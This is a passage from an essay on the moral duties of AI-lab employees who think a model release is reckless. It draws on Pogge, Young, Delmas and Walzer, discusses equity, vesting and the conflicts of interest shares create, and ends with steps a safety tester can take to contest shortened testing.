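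According to Manterola's reconstruction in *Rompecabezas Pogge* (2011), Pogge holds that individuals must not cooperate in upholding unjust institutions unless they protect the victims and work for reform. This is a negative duty, a duty not to harm, but it can require action, just as the duty not to break promises requires someone who has promised to repay a loan to hand over the money. Someone who contributes to an unjust institution and then works to reform it is therefore meeting an obligation and deserves no special credit for generosity.

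Pogge's example is Oskar Schindler, the German industrialist who protected Jewish workers from the Nazis. His factory and taxes supported the Third Reich, but in Pogge's view he fulfilled his duty as completely as if he had left Germany, and did far more for the victims than he could have by leaving. Manterola concludes that a person in an unjust country has three options. She can leave, stay and contribute to the injustice without making up for it, or stay and make up for her contribution. Only the second violates the duty. The engineer has all three options, whereas leaving is impossible in the case of global poverty because nobody can leave the planet.

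If she stays, she has to decide how to make up for her part. Most of the people she is helping to endanger have not been harmed yet, and nobody could compensate them after a catastrophe that killed them, so whatever she does must lower the risk beforehand. She could protect the potential victims by spending some of the next six months building the missing safeguards, and pursue reform by pressing for a rule that the company release nothing without them. Manterola also counts donations to bodies such as Oxfam as a kind of compensation, so the engineer might help fund outside safety research, though a donation that had no effect on the danger would not make up for adding to it.

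Few employees can fairly compare themselves to Schindler, who took great personal risks and saved more than a thousand people. The engineer has more in common with the working people of Manchester, another of Pogge's examples. In 1787, 11,000 of them signed a petition against slavery, although many made their living by processing cotton from slave plantations. Women in the movement refused to buy sugar that slaves had grown. Manterola uses this case to answer critics who say that Pogge asks too much. The petitioners, she writes, presumably kept their jobs, families and friends while forming a pressure group. She thinks that Pogge asks little more than this of comfortable people today, and that most of them do less than the petitioners did.

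But the Manchester campaign had time. Parliament did not ban the slave trade until 1807 and did not abolish slavery in most of the empire until the 1830s. An engineer who thinks the dangerous release is six months away cannot assume that a modest effort, repeated patiently, will succeed before then.

### How much effort is enough

The philosopher Debra Satz asked Pogge how exactly to divide responsibility among ordinary citizens. According to Manterola, Pogge conceded that nobody can do it precisely, though people with more privilege and education bear more. He denied that this imprecision excuses anyone. He thought that almost all rich people fail to make up for even the lowest estimate of their share of the harm.

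Pogge adds in a note that people should not use the lowest estimate anyway. The poor are so much worse off that an underestimate harms them far more than an overestimate harms the rich. The engineer can reason similarly. If she isn't sure whether she owes two hours a week or five, guessing too high takes up some of her evenings, while guessing too low leaves other people in more danger. But the same argument applies again at five hours and at ten, so it is a good reason to avoid stingy estimates, but she can't use it to decide how much is enough.

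In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), Liam Murphy argued that a duty to help others never requires more of a person than it would if everyone did their part. Suppose it would take 2,000 hours of drafting, testing and argument to win the new release rule, and 200 employees think the company needs it. Each person's fair share is ten hours. If only 20 of them do anything, each would have to work 100 hours for the campaign to succeed. On Murphy's principle, they may still stop at ten, even though the campaign would then fail.

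Murphy was writing about helping people in general, and his limit is less persuasive for someone who is partly responsible for the danger. If two people carelessly knock a man into a river and one of them runs away, the other has to carry out the whole rescue. The engineer's share of the work is therefore a minimum, and she should be willing to do more when colleagues do nothing, at least while the extra work has a real chance of succeeding and doesn't ruin her life.

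The modest view is easy to abuse. An employee who posts a worried comment in a company channel twice a year may feel she has done her part and go on contributing with an easier conscience than if she had said nothing. Thoreau's complaint about people who hesitate, regret and petition applies to her, but not to everyone who petitions, since the people of Manchester risked their livelihoods by petitioning.

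For her effort to count as real, the engineer should ask someone who can make the change for something specific enough that she can tell whether she got it, and she should follow up. She might ask the head of her division to hold the release until the filters pass an agreed test, and to answer within a month. If he refuses or doesn't answer in time, she has to try something else, such as approaching the safety committee with two colleagues. If she already knows that she would carry on as before whatever he said, her request was only a gesture. How hard the request is for her is weaker evidence of a real effort, because an easy request sometimes works and a painful one can be pointless.

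Some acts are also too serious for reform work to offset. If an employee's manager asks her to conceal a failed safety test, she can't make up for concealing it by campaigning for better tests. Pogge's argument best fits contributions spread across a large institution, where one person's refusal would change little, and it doesn't justify personally committing a specific wrong.

### More than modest: Young and Delmas

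The political philosopher Iris Marion Young developed her account of responsibility by thinking about sweatshops. *Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young, 2005) describes how the American retailer J.C. Penney bought clothes from the Philippines through an American importer. The importer dealt with a Philippine exporter, which hired a contractor. The contractor used many smaller factories, some of which sent work out to people's homes. J.C. Penney had more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries. People at the far end of such chains often worked 10 to 16 hours a day in hot, unsafe buildings, and those who tried to organise risked dismissal or worse.

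Factory owners say they cannot afford to treat workers better, because they barely make a profit and competitors would undercut them. Young accepts that this is often partly true. She still blames owners who break labour law or managers who abuse workers, under what she calls the liability model, which traces a harm to the people at fault. But punishing them does not remove the competitive pressure, and two more factories are likely to open for each one that closes.

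Young therefore adds a social connection model, in which everyone whose actions contribute to the processes that produce an injustice shares a responsibility to change those processes, whether or not they deserve blame. This responsibility mainly concerns the future, and people can meet it only by joining with others, since one shopper who boycotts a brand changes nothing in the factories. She also thinks this approach has a practical advantage, because people who are accused defend themselves or blame someone else, which delays the remedy.

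AI companies explain their haste much as the factory owners explain the wages they pay, by pointing to less scrupulous competitors. If they are right, persuading one company to behave better will not be enough, and employees who contribute to the race share a responsibility to change the terms on which all the companies compete. The engineer would then have reason to support binding rules for the whole industry as well as a safer release at her own company. The comparison is imperfect because nobody directs the whole sweatshop chain, whereas a few identifiable leaders will decide about the release in six months. Those leaders are accountable under the ordinary liability model, and the engineer should not overlook that when she considers the shared structure.

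Young recognised that most people take part in many unjust processes and cannot work to change them all. The 2006 version of her essay began to set out how a person might reason about this, and her posthumous book *Responsibility for Justice* (2011) has four grounds for deciding how much responsibility someone should take:

- Power is the ability to influence the process. The engineer can't order a delay, but she knows how the training run works and which safeguards the company could add to it in time, so her manager has to take her technical objections seriously.
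- Privilege is the advantage a person gets from the process. Privileged people can usually change their behaviour without suffering serious deprivation. A highly paid engineer has this advantage, and what she owes because of her pay and shares raises further questions of its own.
- Interest is what a person stands to gain from a change. Young included the victims here, since sweatshop workers have the strongest reason to end sweatshops. AI staff who expect a catastrophe expect to be among its victims, along with their children.
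- Collective ability is the power that people have because they already belong to a group that can act together. The engineer works every day with people who share her skills and, in many cases, her worries. A member of the public who is just as worried has no comparable group to join.

The engineer has a good deal of each. Young did not specify how much anyone must sacrifice, so her grounds alone don't make the duty demanding. But they do mean that an employee can't avoid the duty by arguing that the harm isn't her fault, that she could achieve nothing alone, or that the people in charge are to blame.

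Candice Delmas makes a stronger argument in *A Duty to Resist* (2018). Philosophers who think people should obey the law usually appeal to a duty to support just institutions, fairness, a duty to rescue people in grave danger, or the obligations of membership in a political community. Delmas argues that under serious injustice these same principles require people to resist and can justify breaking the law, sometimes covertly.

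Delmas was writing about citizens and states, but part of her reasoning also applies to companies. An employee who feels that loyalty forbids her to make trouble for her team could follow Delmas and reply that belonging to a group gives her a special reason to stop it from doing something terrible. The duty to rescue applies too, since she can see a danger that the public cannot. Delmas's case for covert resistance is harder to apply to companies. An engineer who secretly sabotaged a training run would deceive the colleagues responsible for keeping it safe, and might produce a model that nobody understands.

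On the demanding view, the engineer should press her managers and organise her colleagues, and accept that she may lose a promotion or her job as a result. Thoreau's quiet exit would not be enough. If she left, she would still have knowledge and credibility that few outsiders have, and would owe some effort to use them.

### The objection that this asks too much

An employee with little money or security could lose a lot by following this advice. In the United States, a worker on an H-1B visa, the usual visa for skilled foreign staff, normally has at most 60 days after losing her job to find a new employer, change her immigration status or leave the country. Her husband's right to live there may depend on hers, and her children may be halfway through school. Other employees support parents abroad or need the company's health insurance for a sick child.

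Thoreau noticed this kind of fear in his neighbours, who dreaded what disobedience would do to their property and families. He admitted that this was hard and made it impossible to live both honestly and comfortably. His solution was to own almost nothing, rent or squat somewhere, and raise a small crop. Thoreau had no children, and his solution doesn't help someone with a daughter on dialysis. Even the withdrawal view, which seems the least demanding of the three because it involves no campaigning, may require a vulnerable employee to give up a job she depends on.

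Defenders of the demanding view can answer that the prospect of severe hardship changes what a person must do but does not cancel the duty. Someone who would have to leave the country if she lost her job can still record test results accurately, answer a reviewer's questions truthfully, and add her name to a request that many colleagues are making. She may reasonably leave writing and presenting the request to others. Since people can meet Young's shared responsibility only by acting together, they can also divide the risks so that those with savings and permanent residence take the greatest ones. Senior staff who encourage junior colleagues to speak up owe them protection when they do.

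This answer works only if people are honest about what they stand to lose. Losing the right to live in one's home is very different from having to move to a smaller house, and an engineer who has earned a high salary for several years may be freer than she feels. It would help her to work out how many months her family could live on their savings and how long she would need to find another job. If their savings would last 18 months and she could find a job in three, her family's needs are a reason to plan carefully but a weak reason to stay silent.

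A harder version of the objection is that if even a tiny reduction in the chance of extinction is worth thousands of lives in expectation, it seems that every employee should sacrifice everything for it, whatever their visa status. Young considered a similar position, that everyone must reduce suffering everywhere until they begin to suffer themselves, and agreed with critics who find it unsatisfactory. One can take the stakes seriously without accepting a limitless duty. The estimates are very uncertain, and people who exhaust themselves or lose their homes are seldom effective for long. A movement that expects ruinous sacrifice from its most vulnerable members will also attract few of them.

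### Dirty hands

An employee who stays to reform her company has to keep helping it while she tries. Philosophers call one form of this difficulty the problem of dirty hands. Michael Walzer's *Political Action: The Problem of Dirty Hands* (1973) describes a decent candidate who can win an election only by promising school-building contracts to a dishonest local party boss. Walzer thought the candidate might be right to make the deal but would still be guilty of something.

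Sætra, Coeckelbergh and Danaher (2023), in *The AI Ethicist's Dirty Hands Problem*, apply the idea to ethicists who worry about large technology companies. An ethicist who works inside such a company, or takes its money, is close to the people with power and may persuade them. But she also helps the company look responsible, as Ellen says safety staff do. Critics call this ethics-washing. Insiders may also drift towards small technical problems and come to share the company's outlook. An ethicist who stays outside keeps her credibility, but perhaps nobody with power will listen to her. She may not be independent either, since technology companies also fund universities and research institutes.

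Sætra and colleagues give the example of Timnit Gebru, a researcher who tried to change Google from within. She was seemingly forced out after she co-wrote a paper on the dangers of large language models, and she then founded an independent institute. They conclude that people should work both inside and outside companies, but they expect insiders to change a company's direction only slightly and think that fundamental change needs government regulation. They suggest that an insider test how free she is to speak by imagining that she reports a harmful effect of the company's work, first internally and then in public, and asking whether the company would resist, ignore her or punish her.

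They give reasons for their low expectations of insiders but no measurements, and a slight change might matter a great deal if it meant a dangerous model came out with its safeguards in place. But an engineer is more complicit than an ethicist, who can at least try to take a company's money while giving it little except criticism. The engineer's main product is the model, and she cannot keep her job without delivering it.

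Walzer and Pogge would also disagree about whether she can be free of guilt. Pogge holds that a person who adequately makes up for her contribution has done nothing wrong by contributing, while Walzer holds that some guilt remains even if she was right to stay. Walzer's account seems better suited to her situation when nobody can tell whether the efforts at reform outweigh the danger, because an engineer who still feels uneasy is more likely to keep checking.

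### How the duty varies with rank

Accounting for rank reduces much of the disagreement between the three views. The modest view is reasonable for a junior engineer who has little say in the release and could lose a great deal by objecting. It makes little sense for an executive, because people press for reform when they need somebody else to make a change. An executive who can delay the release herself should not merely express concern about it. She also usually has enough money to withstand the consequences.

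But job title is only a rough guide to what someone owes, as the example of the tester's signature showed. A junior tester who alone knows that a safeguard failed has a strong duty to report it, even if she owes very little effort on other questions. An executive whose colleagues have outvoted her has less power than her position suggests, though she can still take her objection to the board.

The withdrawal view is right that no amount of reform work entitles a person of any rank to carry out an act she believes to be gravely wrong. Beyond that, what she owes should grow with her power over the decision and shrink with the harm that acting would do to her and her dependants. The engineer, who is well paid and hard to replace quickly, therefore owes considerably more than a worried conversation at home. The table applies each view to the planned release, assuming that all three employees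 believe it is reckless.

| View | Junior engineer | Safety lead | Executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | Stop working on the release and leave if the company won't allow it. She need not campaign afterwards. | Refuse to approve tests she thinks inadequate, and resign if the company insists. | Stop the release if she has the authority, and otherwise resign rather than carry it out. |
| Modest | Work honestly, make a specific request to someone who can act, and join colleagues' reasonable requests. | Give decision-makers the full results, propose particular safeguards and spend regular working time on getting them adopted. | Delay the release until the safeguards are ready, pay for them and accept an ordinary commercial loss. |
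| Demanding | Help to organise colleagues and risk her promotion. She should risk her job only if her family's home and basic needs are secure. | Risk her job by withholding approval and taking her objection to the board, and protect junior staff who speak up. | Risk her position and much of her wealth to stop the release, and press for rules that bind competitors too. |

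## What pay and shares change

So far the engineer's money has mattered mainly because it lets her take risks. It may matter in three other ways. If she profits from a reckless release, she might owe something even if she did nothing to bring it about. If she owns part of the company, she might be answerable as an owner for what it does. And standing to gain might make her see less danger than she otherwise would. A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the others.

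### Profiting from a wrong

Suppose a vandal diverts a stream away from one farm, and the water happens to run onto a neighbour's land and double her harvest. In *On Benefiting from Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Daniel Butt argued that innocent people in this position can still owe compensation to the victim. He thought that anyone who sincerely condemns an injustice will want to undo its effects, so it is inconsistent to condemn it and keep the benefits. But he limited the duty so that the neighbour need not end up worse off than if the stream had never been diverted.

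Norbert Anwander had already questioned duties of this kind in *Contributing and Benefiting* (2005), a reply to Pogge. Pogge treated profiting from unjust institutions, like contributing to them, as a source of responsibility. Anwander answered that benefiting does not by itself wrong anyone, and that when it seems wrong, there is usually another reason, such as that the beneficiary helps keep the injustice going. For example, someone who buys stolen goods gives thieves a reason to steal more. A journalist who wins a prize for exposing a dangerous AI release has also profited from it, but few people would say she owes the public anything for that.

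Both accounts give the engineer a duty because she contributes to the wrong as well as benefiting from it. They disagree about a colleague who left before the company planned the release but kept $3 million in shares. If none of her work went into the model, Anwander would say that she owes nothing for the gain. Butt would say that she owes only the part that came from the wrong. If the company would be worth a tenth less had it waited for the safeguards, she owes the $300,000 she gained from its recklessness and may keep the other $2.7 million. Nobody can really calculate that tenth, and a careful company might have been worth more. There may also be no victim to compensate yet, in which case the money would do most good if she spent it on reducing the danger.

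In *Voluntary Benefits from Wrongdoing* (2014), Avia Pasternak argued that people who willingly benefit from wrongdoing can owe more than people who had no choice. An employee signs for her shares, whereas the neighbour could not easily stop the water. If she accepted them before her company weakened its safety promises, she did not knowingly agree to profit from the change, but that is harder to claim if she accepts another grant afterwards.

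Anwander seems right about most current staff, whose duty to press for reform comes mainly from the work they do. The duty that comes from benefiting matters more for former employees and outside investors, who may have contributed little. Wealth also matters in the way Young said privilege does, because wealthy people can attempt reform with less hardship.

### Owning part of the company

William Irvine's *The Ethics of Investing* (1987) argued that investing in a harmful company is wrong because it helps the company. By that test, it matters who receives the money. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and itself sold 956 million of the 980 million shares on offer, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. At $83 each, those shares raised about $79 billion for the company before costs. Existing shareholders sold the rest and kept the proceeds.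 Anyone who now buys a share from another investor gives Anthropic no money.

An employee who takes shares instead of salary funds her company a little, because it keeps cash it would otherwise have paid her. Once she owns the shares, neither keeping nor selling them changes how much money the company has. *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) models the choice between selling and voting. It finds that selling shares in a harmful company tends to achieve little, because less scrupulous investors buy them, whereas voting can bring about the better outcome if most shareholders care even slightly about the harm. This is a reason for her to keep the shares and vote, provided her side can win.

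Staff who hold ordinary shares in Anthropic usually can't decide a shareholder vote. Ordinary Class A shares carry 49.9% of the vote on general matters, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains. The seven co-founders control the other 50.1% through a single special share, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust separately elects most of the board. Anthropic tells buyers that they cannot swing a shareholder vote "regardless of how they vote", according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. Ordinary holders could affect the result if the founders failed to reach a majority among themselves, because the founders' block then generally follows the way the Class A votes divide, as Libnanews' *Anthropic* notes.

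Staff other than the founders also have Class E shares, which give them votes on limited matters but no money, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. As thezvi reads it in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, these votes depend almost entirely on how many shares employees have pledged to charity, and founders and employees together can overrule the trust. A worried employee's vote may therefore matter most on a proposal to weaken the trust, because the founders could need staff support to pass it.

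A small shareholder can also question directors at the annual meeting or propose a resolution, even if she can't win a vote. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance the interests of shareholders, the interests of others the company affects, and a stated public purpose. Delaware law lets shareholders sue to enforce that duty if they together own at least 2% of the company or, if its shares trade on an exchange, $2 million worth if that is less. An engineer with $3 million in Anthropic shares might qualify alone. She would probably lose, since the law protects directors who make an informed, disinterested decision that a sensible person could approve. At OpenAI, which was still private when Anthropic listed, shareholders need the full 2% to sue, which almost no group of staff could reach.

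The engineer owns $3 million of a company worth $1.5 trillion, or two millionths of it, so she has little influence as an owner and little responsibility as one. She has far more influence as an employee, since she may be one of only a few dozen people who can run the company's largest training jobs.

### When staff own their shares and when they can sell

How strongly shares tie an employee to a company depends on the vesting schedule. The table shows a hypothetical $4 million grant that vests monthly over 48 months, except that the employee owns nothing before month 12. It leaves out tax and assumes a constant share price.

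| Leaves after | Keeps | Gives up |
|---|---|---|
| 10 months | Nothing | $4 million |
| 12 months | $1 million | $3 million |
| 14 months | About $1.17 million (14/48) | About $2.83 million (34/48) |
| 36 months | $3 million | $1 million |

An employee who becomes alarmed in month 10 gets $1 million in shares if she stays two more months, then about $83,000 in shares each month after that. If she leaves in month 14, she keeps $1.17 million in shares, so she still has a financial reason to want the company to prosper. The engineer has been at her company for three years. If she has a similar grant and stays until the planned release in six months, she'll gain another $500,000.

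The wait at Anthropic is shorter than in the example. Jacob Coxon, who left the company after four months, said its stock first vests after six, Axios' *Scoop* reported. OpenAI cut its wait from twelve months to six in 2025 and dropped it that December, the Wall Street Journal reported. A recruit who dislikes what she finds at OpenAI can now leave without losing the shares she has earned so far.

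A rising share price increases what employees lose by leaving before their shares vest. In April 2026 Anthropic arranged for staff to sell shares at $25.91, according to Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret*. By the time the company listed at $83 in November, an employee whose unvested shares had been worth $1 million in April would have given up $3.2 million by leaving.

Staff at a private company can usually sell their shares only when the company arranges a sale. In a 2025 buyback, Anthropic let people who had worked there for at least two years sell up to 20% of their shares, capped at $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. OpenAI staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025, at a price that valued the company at $500 billion.

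Anthropic's listing let its employees sell their shares on a public market, within limits. They could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the company publishes its first results early in 2027. After that, according to Mint, most must use a trading plan that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. They can set up a plan only during a five-day window around quarterly results, and many must then wait 60 days to sell, twice the legal minimum. If the engineer had $3 million in Anthropic shares, she could have sold $300,000 at the listing and could sell another $1.05 million after the results. She would need a plan to sell the remaining $1.65 million.

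The founders must wait longer to sell, generally about a year, though they may transfer up to 29% of their holdings after roughly six months, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*. Nobody knows what the shares will be worth by then. They opened at $111.50, closed the first day at about $97, and fell by as much as 10% in early trading the next day, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*.

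Anthropic also matches the shares that staff give to charity. It adds one share for each share donated by employees whose job offers date from 17 May 2024 or later, and three for each share donated by longer-serving employees, according to UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. The company has reserved more than 550 million shares for pledges that staff made before 30 September. In late 2025, after years of delay, OpenAI opened a window for staff to donate equity, The Verge reported.

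### OpenAI's exit agreements

Vested shares are supposed to belong to the employee whatever she does next, but for years OpenAI's contracts let it threaten to take them back. Its staff then held profit participation units, which worked much like shares and gave them a claim on future profits. On 17 May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or reveal that they had made the promise. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the promise, could lose all her vested units.

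Under the terms of their units, OpenAI employees who left had to sign a release of legal claims within 60 days or forfeit the units. They had agreed to those terms long before they saw the release, which OpenAI gave them only when they left and which included the promise of silence. Some had seven days to decide whether to sign. When one former employee hesitated, the company warned that people who did not sign would be unable to take part in future share sales. Since the units had no public market, someone shut out of those sales might hold units worth millions of dollars on paper and never be able to sell them.

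Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 and refused to sign the non-disparagement agreement. He said the equity he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth, and the New York Times put its value at about $1.7 million. Most people would find it hard to give up that much for the right to criticise a former employer, especially if they had nothing in particular to reveal.

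Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the next day that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published incorporation papers from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave the company wide powers to cancel equity or prevent its sale. He is responsible for the terms he signed, though the signature doesn't prove that he lied, since executives sign many documents they have not read closely. His assurance that OpenAI had never used the power doesn't show that the provision had no effect, because an employee who stays silent for fear of losing her shares gives the company no reason to take them.

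On 23 May OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from their promise of silence, unless the company had made a matching promise to them. In June it said it would give current and former employees the same access to share sales. Anthropic had a milder version of the problem. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, wrote in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had included promises not to criticise the company, and that it would stop including such promises and would not enforce the old ones.

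The practice has become harder to repeat at a listed company, because former staff can sell their shares on an exchange without the company's help. At a private company, an employee still has to check the terms of her shares. The dangerous clauses let the company cancel vested shares, buy them back cheaply, exclude her from sales, or make her keep the agreement itself secret. She should look for them before she accepts the grant, while she can still negotiate, and ask in writing whether she'll have to sign anything else when she leaves.

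### Whether shares distort judgement

Even an employee who is free to speak may not want to. The closest evidence comes from accounting fraud. *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting* (2016), by Andrew Call, Simi Kedia and Shivaram Rajgopal, examines stock options at more than 600 American companies accused of misstating their accounts. These options give an employee the right to buy shares later at a price fixed today, so they become worthless if the share price falls below it. Ordinary staff often know about false accounts before outsiders do, but exposing them will probably lower the share price.

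Call and his colleagues found that companies accused of misreporting gave staff below the top executives more stock options during the years of misreporting than in other years, and more than similar companies that nobody had accused. Among the accused companies, those that gave more options in those years were less likely to face an allegation from a whistleblower.

The study cannot show that the options kept anyone quiet. Companies that grant more options may differ in other ways, perhaps by having happier and more loyal staff, and the sample leaves out undiscovered frauds. Options also lose their value more suddenly than the shares that AI companies now mostly give. False accounts are illegal, whereas most of the AI risks that staff worry about are lawful, which could make silence even easier to justify. The finding supports the suspicion that equity discourages people from taking bad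 news outside the company, but it is not a reliable guide to the size of the effect at AI companies.

The options study doesn't show whether silent employees knew about the wrongdoing or had talked themselves out of seeing it. Experiments on self-serving judgement suggest that the second happens easily. For *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of people documents from a real lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. One person in each pair played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Each privately guessed the judge's award, with a small bonus for accuracy, and then the pair tried to agree on a settlement.

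When people knew their roles before reading, those playing the motorcyclist guessed about $18,600 more on average than their opponents, and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their roles only after reading, the gap was about $6,900, and only 6% failed to settle. Both groups read the same evidence and earned money for accurate guesses, but those who already knew their roles interpreted the evidence in their own side's favour.

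An engineer who joins an AI company learns her role before she reads most of the evidence. The participants took sides for about an hour and played for a few dollars, while she may hold her shares for years, with millions at stake. She also has more time to reconsider, and colleagues who will argue with her. Her bias could therefore be larger or smaller than theirs, but she is very unlikely to have none.

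None of this makes her conclusion wrong. Amodei's wealth doesn't make his argument for careful competition any better or worse. Critics have interests too. A campaigner, for example, may depend on donors who expect alarming news. People with valuable shares, including Marks and Hubinger, have also issued some of the bluntest warnings, though nobody can tell how many of their colleagues kept quiet.

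### Whether owners have a reason to be careful

Some people think that owning shares makes staff more careful about safety, because a disaster could bring ruinous lawsuits and drive away customers, which would hurt the company's owners. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about children's safety, after resisting shareholders who had tried for years to raise the issue. An employee with shares who had pressed Meta to listen would have been protecting her own savings. Limits on selling strengthen the argument, because a founder who can't sell for a year has to care how the company will be doing then, while someone who could sell tomorrow might not.

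This works well for dangers that would hurt the company about as much as the public, such as theft of the model weights or a scandal over a faulty product. It works badly for the largest dangers, because a shareholder can lose no more than her shares. Suppose that releasing a model early has a 99% chance of raising the company's value by a fifth and a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe that leaves it worthless. The expected value of the engineer's $3 million in shares rises to $3.56 million. Judged by her shares alone, the gamble looks excellent, because the calculation leaves out the people the catastrophe would harm. Her shares also give her no added reason to avoid a catastrophe that would kill everyone, since she wouldn't be alive to miss the money.

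Shares also affect how an employee deals with a danger she has noticed. As an owner, she wants the company to fix it but doesn't want the public to hear of it. That may explain how the optimistic view of ownership and the options study can both be right. Equity could make people quicker to repair a fault inside the company and slower to tell a regulator about one the company refuses to repair.

### Ways to reduce the conflict

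The easiest remedy is to disclose one's stake, but it may also be the weakest. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the money in a jar of coins they had seen only briefly from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jar more closely sent each of them a suggestion. Advisers who were paid more when the estimate was accurate suggested about $16 on average. Those who were paid more when it was high suggested about $20, or about $24 if they had to disclose this incentive. The estimators trusted the disclosed advice less, but not enough to correct for the exaggeration. Perhaps the advisers felt that giving a warning entitled them to exaggerate more.

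When everyone at a company owns shares, an employee who discloses her own tells her colleagues almost nothing. She should still disclose them when she speaks to officials or journalists, who may not know about them. Decisions should involve someone without a stake, which is why Anthropic's trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company. An individual employee can similarly ask a well-informed friend outside the industry to check her reasoning.

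In a later experiment with the same lawsuit, Babcock and colleagues asked some participants to list the weaknesses of their own side's case before they bargained. Only 4% of those pairs failed to settle, compared with 35% of pairs who did not make the list. Before she learns how the share price has reacted to the planned release, the engineer could likewise write down the best case that it is reckless and what evidence would convince her.

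Selling removes more of the conflict, but only for shares the engineer already owns. After selling $3 million in vested shares, she would still have $1 million to gain by staying another year. If she sells because she knows of a serious safety failure that investors haven't heard about, she may also commit insider trading. Anthropic's preset plans reduce that danger and keep her from reconsidering every time the price moves. According to Mint, a wealth adviser to Anthropic staff pointed out that someone who reads alarming news in the morning can't change her plan at once. To protect her judgement, she should choose a plan that sells steadily and then leave it alone, accepting that she may miss a gain as large as the one between April and November.

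Giving shares away keeps the donor from profiting. Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, moved their stake into a nonprofit for that reason, as KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reported. But a pledge to give later leaves much of the conflict in place, and many Anthropic employees can't give away most of their shares until spring 2027. If a longer-serving employee with a three-for-one match pledges $1 million in shares to a malaria charity, the charity stands to receive $4 million. If the share price halves before she can donate, it loses $2 million of that. She may then want the company to prosper for admirable reasons, which are harder to distrust than greed.

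People rarely give everything away. Anthropic's founders have pledged 80% of their equity. Financial Express lists about 245 million shares for Amodei, worth some $20 billion at the listing price, so he would keep about $4 billion. *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026) reports that he insisted after the listing that the company would not bend to business pressure. His pledge makes that more believable, although an outsider could fairly say that $4 billion is still a lot to have at stake.

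Saving enough to leave may be the most useful remedy for an ordinary employee, because it reduces both her need for the job and her financial stake in the share price. If the engineer keeps $250,000 after tax from selling shares and her family spends $10,000 a month, she can go 25 months without pay. The savings will last that long only if her spending doesn't rise with the value of her shares. An employee who takes on a large mortgage may be less free to quit with $3 million in shares than she was with $300,000.

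Shares can also give staff a way to press the company. In late 2018 more than two dozen current and former Amazon employees used stock they had received as pay to propose a shareholder resolution asking for a public plan on climate change. More than 8,000 employees signed an open letter supporting it. Amazon's board opposed the resolution, which failed with roughly 30% of the vote at the annual meeting in May 2019. That September, a day before a planned staff walkout, Amazon promised to reach net-zero carbon emissions by 2040 and ordered 100,000 electric delivery vans. The company never said the employees had caused this, and customers and investors were pressing it too. But the resolution gave staff a formal way to make their case and obliged the board to answer in public.

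Anthropic staff could try the same now that the company is listed, but it would be harder. If the founders opposed a resolution, its supporters would need 60% of all the Class A votes to reach the 30% that the Amazon resolution won. Under rules dating from 2020, a shareholder generally must have held $25,000 in voting shares for a year, or smaller amounts for longer, to propose a resolution. The chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission said in 2025 that he wanted to revisit those rules. She must also keep enough shares to qualify until the meeting, so anyone planning to sell everything would need to decide first whether she wants to propose a resolution. Keeping $25,000 in shares would let her propose one while giving her little reason to care about the share price.

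## Raising a safety concern inside the company

An employee who wants to change a decision to release a model will usually start by raising her concern inside the company. The company may make such a decision in days, while a shareholder resolution can take most of a year to reach a vote. The people she speaks to can act at once, and she doesn't have to reveal any company secrets. But the decision stays with the people whose judgement she doubts, and they may ignore her.

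### A tester who loses three weeks

Suppose the safety tester's company normally gives her team four weeks to test a finished model. One Monday her manager tells her that testing must end on Friday because a rival is about to launch a similar model. A release committee will meet the following Tuesday. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had similarly squeezed the safety tests of its GPT-4o model into one week to meet a launch date. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for staff.

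The tester has eight days, and could use them like this:

1. She states the danger and the company promise it bears on. The model might help an untrained person make a biological weapon, and the company has promised in its safety framework to test for this before release. If she only complains that a week is too short, her manager may offer her an assistant.
2. She separates what she knows from what she infers. She knows that two specialists need 15 working days to finish the biology test. She infers that a shorter test could miss something serious.
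3. She finds out who decides and by when. Her manager passed on the new schedule but didn't set it, so she needs to reach the committee's chair before Tuesday.
4. She asks for a specific change, which is to postpone the release by three weeks. She adds a second-best option, such as releasing the model only to a few trusted customers until the specialists have finished.
5. She discloses her own interests. She owns shares that a delay might hurt, and she designed one of the tests that the company wants to shorten.
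6. She records the answer by emailing her manager a short summary of what he decided and why, and asking him to correct any mistakes. She keeps the record on the company's own systems.
7. She escalates if he refuses or doesn't answer by Wednesday. She tells him first, then goes to the head of safety, the executive responsible for the framework and, if the danger is grave enough, the board.
8. She sets a date for judging the result. A month after the release, she will check whether the specialists finished their test and whether the next model has its four weeks back.

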